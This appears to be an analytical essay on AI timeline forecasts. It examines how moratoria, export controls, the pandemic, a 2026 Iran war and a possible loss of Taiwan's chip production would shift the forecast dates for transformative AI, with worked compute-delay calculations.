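One state's pause probably does little to slow the largest training runs, because developers can build elsewhere. It would matter more if other states copied it. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that supporters of AI feared New York's one-year moratorium would embolden Democrats across the country. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York.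 Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

The pressure has increased in New York. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul in December. This looks a little like the path from temporary pause to lasting restriction that Barnett described, although the pause's original year has not yet ended.

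State governments have also tried to speed up construction. Bernard (2026) tracks American data centre bills for an environmental justice group. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, he reports that about 98 of the 308 bills he reviewed in 2025, which covered the previous few years, introduced or increased incentives for development (32 percent). In the 2026 legislative sessions, only about 54 of 473 did (11 percent). Bernard attributes the change to local concerns about data centres combined with a broader backlash against AI. Many of these bills will never become law, but the counts suggest that the same boom can first attract political support and then provoke opposition. A model that included only one of these responses would have been wrong about part of the period.

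The restrictions are also local, which fits the view in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that domestic regulation is more feasible than international restraint. Developers can avoid a local rule by moving, so a global model should give it much less weight than an agreement among the main chip-producing countries.

New York acted more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. A delay that long would hardly matter to a forecast centred on 2040, but it would use up all the time in one centred on 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that politics would move faster. When Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario in August, its biggest error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen as predicted. They suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

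### The case for leaving shocks out

Conditional forecasts are useful to people who can choose the policy in question. A legislator deciding whether to ban large training runs needs to know what would happen with the ban and without it. A forecast that includes a 30 percent chance of the ban mixes the two outcomes, so it doesn't show what would happen in either case.

But this reason covers only events that the reader controls. An American senator can vote on an American ban but can't decide whether China starts a crash programme or invades Taiwan. The senator needs a forecast conditional on American policy that includes all the other events. Someone planning to retrain workers controls none of these events, so they need to know when the AI will actually arrive.

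Nobody knows the probability of a war very well, which is another reason to leave it out of a model, but leaving it out has the same effect on the forecast as setting that probability to zero. This was unusually easy to see in an early web tool, *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), where every event's probability started at zero. The tool listed events that might happen before AGI, including a global catastrophe, further concentration of chip production, and a rush by major nations towards AGI or away from it. Readers could enter their own probabilities or use Kokotajlo's hasty guesses, then generate a random future.

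Modellers treat other kinds of ignorance differently. Cotra, for example, was uncertain about the compute requirement, so she gave it a very wide distribution. Keeping war separate does make mistakes easier to diagnose, because a forecaster who combines everything in one number can't easily tell later whether the technical or the political estimate was wrong. Publishing both numbers would keep that advantage without setting the chance of war to zero.

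Readers can also add their own probabilities, but this is hard to do correctly. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2035 if no ban occurs, and a reader sees a 20 percent chance of a ban that would last beyond that year. If the ban is unrelated to AI progress, the chance of AGI falls to 40 percent. If governments would impose the ban only where progress was fast enough to produce AGI by 2035, the chance falls to 30 percent, because the full 20 points come out of the original 50. A reader who multiplied 50 percent by the 80 percent chance of no ban would get 40 percent in both cases, missing half of the ban's effect in the second.

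Kokotajlo's tool had the same problem because it ignored links between events. He suggested working in five-year steps and revising the probabilities after each one. This lets the forecast account for political responses to AI progress, but the user has to revise the probabilities by hand.

The AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but Rodriguez and Cox report that its forecasters see a 5 to 20 percent chance of Plan A, the international agreement they propose, or something like it. The plan's effect on a forecast also depends on how much delay it would cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even under Plan A, so it would affect a forecast very differently from a ban that kept AI at its present level.

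None of this helps readers who don't notice the condition. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected reports in several newspapers, including the *Guardian*. Some had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. Four newspapers had also implied that the date on the model's website was Kokotajlo's, despite a note in the top-left corner that it used Lifland's inputs. These mistakes concerned medians and authorship, not wars or bans, but a condition stated in a paragraph is probably at least as easy to miss as a note beside the graph. The group eventually changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Forecasters who worry about misreadings could likewise show a forecast with shocks next to the one without them.

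### Which way the omissions push

Models that include the money better AI attracts but leave out the opposition it provokes will tend to forecast AGI too early. Davidson's model and GATE both have this bias. It should be largest for slow takeoffs, which give voters and governments more time to act.

A spending ceiling based on past megaprojects could make a forecast too late, but Cotra's is too high to have much effect before the 2040s. Her assumption that spending grows slowly towards that ceiling matters much more, because it rules out a crash programme in the 2020s or 2030s. Her model also leaves out bans, which biases the forecast towards being too early. Whether the forecast is too early or too late overall depends on whether a crash programme or a ban is more likely, and on how long each would last.

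The effect of a crash programme also depends on what causes it. Suppose again that a model gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2035, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a crash programme strong enough to produce AGI by then whatever else happens. If the programme is unrelated to AI progress, it raises the chance to 60 percent. If governments start one only after seeing progress that would have produced AGI by 2035 anyway, the chance stays at 50 percent, although AGI may arrive earlier within the period. A ban with the same trigger has a larger effect than an unrelated ban, as the fall to 30 percent shows. Treating both as responses to AI progress therefore tends to lower the probability of AGI by a given year, even if bans and crash programmes are equally likely.

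These are extreme cases, and real governments also respond to rivals, elections and accidents. A country that is behind might start a crash programme because its own progress is slow, which would make mobilization matter more.

So far, the models' underestimates of algorithmic progress have hidden any bias from leaving out politics. As Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson more or less predicted the recent boom in data centre construction. But that boom came before the first statewide moratorium, so their success is weak evidence that models can keep ignoring political opposition.

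## How far a shock would move the forecast date

Compute-based forecasts assume such fast growth that even a severe one-off loss of compute would delay the forecast date only a little. At the growth rates in Cotra's biological anchors report, losing half of all available compute would delay transformative AI (TAI) by about nine months. A long interruption to growth would cause a much longer delay, because there would be no growth to make up for the loss. The delays calculated in the following pages are illustrations based on the models' growth rates, not results the modellers published.

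### Converting lost compute into lost time

Before spending reaches its ceiling in Cotra's model, it doubles every 2 years, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, depending on the anchor, so 2.5 is a fair middle value. Each year, spending therefore contributes 0.5 doublings and the other two factors contribute 0.4 each. Effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, and a loss converts into a delay as follows:

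delay in years = doublings lost / doublings per year

Halving compute loses one doubling, which at a growth rate of 1.3 doublings a year delays the forecast date by 0.77 years, or about nine months. If spending stops growing for five years and then resumes its old growth rate without catching up, compute ends up 2.5 doublings behind, a delay of 1.9 years. If all growth stops, the delay equals the length of the halt. A mobilization that multiplies spending by ten adds 3.3 doublings and brings the date forward by about 2.6 years.

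Once spending reaches the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3 percent or 0.04 doublings a year. Effective compute then doubles 0.84 times a year, and losing half of it delays the forecast date by 14 months. Under the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms have also reached the model's limit by then, so nearly all the remaining growth comes from cheaper chips, and the same loss delays the date by more than two years.

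The last column of the table uses the recent growth rates from the opening worked example.

| Shock | Cotra's rates, before the ceiling | At the ceiling | At the ceiling, algorithms at their limit | Recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of effective compute per year | 1.3 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| Half of compute lost | 9 months later | 14 months later | 27 months later | 3 months later |
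| No growth in spending for five years | 1.9 years later | 3 months later | 6 months later | 2.3 years later |
| No progress at all for five years | 5 years later | 5 years later | 5 years later | 5 years later |
| Ten times the spending | 2.6 years earlier | Not possible | Not possible | 10 months earlier |

Faster growth in compute reduces the delay from a one-off loss, but it doesn't shorten a halt. At recent growth rates, destroying a fifth of the world's AI compute would delay the forecast date by about a month. These figures apply to the whole industry. When Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, the estimated effect on the date was only a few days.

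Once spending has reached its ceiling, a spending freeze would barely move the forecast date, because spending would hardly be growing anyway. A depression would delay it more. A 29 percent fall in output, the average in Barro's list of disasters, would lower the ceiling by the same proportion and delay the date by seven months, or by 13 months if algorithms had also reached their limit.

The 2.6 years gained from mobilization is a best case. In the simplified run of Cotra's model described earlier, spending reaches its ceiling in 2042 and developers cross the medium-horizon threshold in 2044. Multiplying spending by ten in 2035 would bring it close to the ceiling, but affordable compute would still be far below the requirement. By 2042 ordinary growth would have produced the same budget, so TAI would still become affordable in 2044. Mobilization brings the date forward in this model only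 if the requirement is low enough for developers to meet it before ordinary spending growth reaches the ceiling.

The extra money may also buy less compute than these figures assume. If ten times the spending bought only twice as many chips, as in the example based on GATE's steep expansion costs, the gain would shrink from 2.6 years to nine months.

The nine-month delay from losing half of compute is based on compute growing by the same percentage afterwards. This estimate is too pessimistic if a war destroys data centres but spares the factories that make chips. Suppose an attack destroys half of the world's AI chips while chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year. Capacity falls to where it was nine months earlier. After a year of new deliveries it is only three months behind its old path, and after two years about one month. This assumes that buyers can pay for the chips and have somewhere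 to put them.

### Small yearly risks over long periods

How much a shock should change a forecast also depends on how likely it is. If a major shock has the same chance h of happening each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance per year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 79% |

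The bottom row is close to what the 2023 Metaculus forecast for an invasion of Taiwan implied, and the middle row roughly matches Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for a severe war of any kind.

Cotra's 2020 forecast was centred on about 2050, so a 2 percent yearly risk gives a 45 percent chance of a major shock before then. Her probability of TAI rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, so if a shock were certain and delayed TAI by five years, it would lower the chance of TAI by 2050 by about ten points. Because the shock has only a 45 percent chance, the probability falls by a little over four points, from 47 to about 43 percent. The median moves back by two or three years, which is worth including but small compared with the 50 years between the medians from her aggressive and conservative inputs.

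If a forecast's median is only two years away, the same shock has just a 4 percent chance of occurring before then. Even if the shock ruled out TAI for a decade, it would lower the chance of TAI by the median date only from 50 percent to about 48 percent. Leaving out shocks therefore mattered more for Cotra's forecast in 2020 than it does for the AI Futures Project's forecasts now. If the shock did occur, though, a five-year delay would extend a two-year wait to seven years, making it three and a half times as long.

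Crash programmes also become more likely over a longer period. If a war that delays TAI by 2.6 years and a mobilization that brings it forward by 2.6 years are equally likely, leaving out both will hardly change the median but will make the forecast's range of dates too narrow. The possible speed-up is smaller than the possible delay, because a mobilization can't produce TAI before it begins, while a ban could last for decades.

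Assuming a constant yearly chance of a shock is a simplification, because the risk of a ban probably rises as AI improves, and tension over Taiwan varies over time.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause in AI training may delay the forecast date by less than its own length if chips and algorithms keep improving during it. The next table shows the delay from a five-year interruption at Cotra's rates before the ceiling. It assumes that developers would otherwise have crossed the threshold some time after the interruption ended.

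| What stops for five years | Doublings lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs | 0 | None |
| Growth in spending | 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| Growth in spending and algorithmic progress | 4.5 | 3.5 years |
| All three kinds of progress | 6.5 | 5 years |

In the first case, developers keep buying chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. Over five years, the effective compute available for a training run doubles 6.5 times, so the first legal run can use about 90 times as much as the last one before the ban. If developers would have crossed the threshold two years into the ban, they cross it three years later than they otherwise would, but if they would have crossed it after the ban ended, there is no delay.

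Assuming no delay is probably too optimistic, because developers who expected a long ban would have built fewer data centres, and researchers might miss algorithmic improvements that only show up in large runs.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explores a more worrying kind of catch-up, in which a pause makes the eventual takeoff faster. In its model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each of the three can improve only by a fixed amount, and the part developers haven't yet used is called an overhang. Takeoff begins when capability reaches the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP, the requirement in Davidson's best guess.

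Because the threshold is fixed, slower progress in one factor means the others have to contribute more before takeoff begins. For example, if a pause stops software research while companies keep buying better chips, AI eventually reaches the threshold with more hardware and less efficient software. Many software improvements are then still available, and the larger supercomputers can run more AI researchers to find them.

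Before takeoff, developers use up about 3.7 percent of what remains in each pool every year. Afterwards the basic rate is 100 times higher, but the model divides it by a delay for each factor, such as the time needed to build a supercomputer. The rate for software also rises with the fourth root of investment. A 10,000-fold increase in investment would let developers run 100 times as many AI researchers, which the model assumes would make research ten times as fast.

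The post illustrates this by tripling how fast developers use up the investment pool before takeoff, and argues that pausing software research would have a similar effect. The peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the link between investment and the number of AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Most of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about how useful thousands of copies of the same AI researcher would be.

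The post's author says the numbers are largely arbitrary. He or she chose the rates to make takeoff start near 2040, as in Davidson's report, and picked the factor of 100 without deriving it from data. Another constant, 1/33, roughly cancels the effect of investment in Davidson's best-guess scenario. The fixed pools are also doubtful because, as one commenter pointed out, the possible increase in spending on the largest run itself doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. The author spent 33 hours on the post and warned that it could be wrong in important ways.

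As a check, the author raised investment growth in Davidson's model, and its takeoff also became faster. This provides some support, but the two models share too many assumptions for the test to be independent.

The illustrative model shows why one delay figure may not fit every milestone, though it does not forecast an arrival date. Suppose a pause delays the start of a three-year takeoff by one year and then makes the takeoff twice as fast. The takeoff would last a year and a half, so it would end six months earlier than without the pause. This extreme case requires software research to stop while investment and hardware continue. A pause that stopped all three would leave the mix at the threshold unchanged, so there would be no reason under this model to expect a faster takeoff.

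### The pandemic and the chip shortage

At least three outside shocks have affected the AI chip supply since 2020. They can be used to test the delay calculations' assumption that a shock reduces the compute available to AI developers. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022.

| Shock | Before | After | Visible break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic and chip shortage, 2020 to 2022 | Nvidia's installed AI compute grew 2.1× in 2019 | It grew 2.5× in 2020, 2.4× in 2021 and 2.6× in 2022 | No |
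| American export controls, October 2022 | Nvidia sold 74,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022 | It sold 77,000, 92,000 and 212,000 in the next three quarters | No |
| Iran war, from early 2026 | AI compute sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5× a year | No clear fall in sales data so far | Not yet |

The pandemic figures are sums of Epoch AI's estimates of computing power across generations of Nvidia chips. Installed compute could keep rising for a while even if sales collapsed, so new additions are a better test of the pandemic's effect. Nvidia added almost three times as much computing power in 2020 as in 2019, and additions more than doubled in both 2021 and 2022. The installed total grew by roughly 20 to 30 percent in every quarter.

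The pandemic was clearly an economic shock, and the chip shortage that followed badly hurt carmakers. AI compute may have avoided similar harm because data-centre chips were a small and profitable part of the industry. But AI compute might have grown even faster without the pandemic, and comparing growth before and after can't rule that out.

Training compute shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010. A 15-year average could easily hide a few slow months in 2020, but any slowdown did not last. Subtracting a year of progress for the pandemic would have made a forecast less accurate.

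### Export controls and the surge that followed

In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's total sales did not fall afterwards. They grew slowly for two quarters, but they had also grown slowly just before the controls, from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 74,000 in the third.

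Spending shows no break either. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI.

One reason is that Nvidia kept selling to China. It designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rules, and these chips made up 19 percent of the AI computing power it sold in the third quarter of 2023. The other reason is that American demand grew. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, and American companies were soon buying all the chips they could get. This demand may have hidden a loss that would otherwise have been obvious.

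An error in measuring chip sales can also look very much like a shock. In the older series used for the pandemic, growth in Nvidia's installed compute drops from 2.6× in 2022 to 1.7× in 2023. Someone with only that series could reasonably conclude that the controls had slowed the growth of world compute. The newer estimates show the reverse, with Nvidia selling almost six times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2023 as in the last quarter of 2022.

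A later restriction had a clearer effect on one product. In 2025 the American government began requiring licences for the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and sales fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter to 17,000 in the third. But the H20 had made up 30 percent of the chips Nvidia sold in the first quarter and only about 3 percent of the computing power. The total computing power Nvidia sold still rose by 40 percent between the first and third quarters.

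Export controls therefore affect where compute goes more than how much of it exists. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese buyers have also found ways around the rules. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The controls would barely change a forecast of the first TAI anywhere, but a forecast of China's first TAI would need to include them.

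### The Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran tested the physical supply chain more directly. In early March, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, forcing them offline and disrupting banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). Iranian strikes also shut down Ras Laffan, an industrial complex in Qatar that had produced nearly a third of the world's helium. Helium prices doubled, as The American Prospect (2026) reports. Chipmakers use helium to control temperatures, prevent unwanted chemical reactions and detect leaks.

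The war also threatened AI chip and memory production. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) explains that two South Korean companies dominate memory production, and that South Korea and Taiwan both import much of their fuel through the Strait of Hormuz. Memory was already scarce. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors, limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the processors did. The AI boom caused that earlier shortage, so a model with feedback between investment and chip supply could produce it without a war.

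Experts disagreed about how much the helium shortage would matter. At the end of March, Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, expected it to barely affect chip sales, because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. By June, Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, was warning that East Asian factories had nearly used up their 60-to-90-day reserves. Kara predicted that chipmakers would have to ration helium and would prioritize AI chips, which earn the highest margins. If so, much of the shortage would fall on chips for phones and cars, and AI developers might hardly be affected.

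Sales data favour Hutcheson so far. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Effective compute also doubled every nine months in Cotra's model, but that rate included better algorithms and rising budgets as well as better chips.

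The estimate does not rule out a small effect from the war. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia's latest fiscal quarter included no sales of Rubin, its next generation. The quarter ended in July, too early to show the full effect of any rationing that began in June.

The most encouraging figure is for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. A severe helium shortage would have made such a rapid increase very difficult, though one supplier could have prospered while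 others struggled.

Spending also kept rising. In May, the security policy think tank CNAS (2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on AI infrastructure. Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

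This spending may be more fragile than it was in 2020. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the same five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that depend on lenders are more exposed to a financial crisis than companies that pay for data centres out of current income, so the pandemic's small effect on AI compute is weak evidence about what a crash would do now.

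A 2 percent yearly chance implies one shock every 50 years, but there have been three in seven years. None of them seems to have set compute growth back by even one doubling. A forecaster who uses a high rate because shocks are common should therefore give most of them a small effect and reserve multi-year delays for events that stop production.

### Losing Taiwan's chips

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors, so losing it would be a far larger shock than anything the AI industry has faced since 2020. A third of the world's helium went offline in March, but factories had reserves, could look for other suppliers and save what remained for their most valuable products. AI chips have no comparable reserve because buyers already want more than manufacturers can make.

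The loss would also affect more than one company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) notes that Nvidia's Rubin platform depends on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. AMD's competing system also relies on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. According to the article, new American factories probably won't make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because labour and water are in short supply.

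Davidson's reviewer puts the delay at 20 months, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at a handful of years. Both published estimates are rough, but the longer one seems more realistic for a destructive war, because the industry would have to replace many Taiwanese suppliers as well as TSMC.

These estimates describe an interruption to chip supply, not a delay to TAI. Suppose AI chip production falls by 90 percent. Chips sold over the past year provide about three-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold, so production at a tenth of that rate would add only about 6 percent a year to the total. Growth in physical compute would nearly stop, but researchers could still improve algorithms.

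At recent rates, spending and better chips provide 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms the other 40 percent. If the largest training run stops growing during the interruption and then resumes its old growth rate without catching up, the delays are as follows.

| Length of interruption | Algorithms improve at full speed | At half speed | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
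| 5 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The middle column is probably the most realistic, because algorithmic research needs chips for experiments. Developers could reduce the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training, or by pooling them across companies. A government that treated the war as a reason to build AI quickly might force them to do so. Combining the chips of three equally large developers would triple the size of the largest possible training run, which is equal to almost five months of progress at recent rates.

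A blockade might be less damaging than an invasion if it left the factories intact. Taiwan imports 97 percent of its energy, according to Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026), so a blockade could stop chip production without an attack on TSMC's factories. Production could restart once fuel and materials arrived, although equipment might need repairs and some customers might already have moved. A six-month interruption would delay the forecast date by three and a half to six months, depending on how much algorithms kept improving in the meantime.

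For a forecast that puts TAI five years away, the 5 percent yearly risk implied by the 2023 Metaculus forecast gives a 23 percent chance of an invasion before then. If an invasion would delay TAI by one to five years, the average delay is three to 14 months. The actual delay is unlikely to be close to that average, because there is about a three-quarters chance of no invasion and therefore no delay, while an invasion would cause a delay of at least a year.
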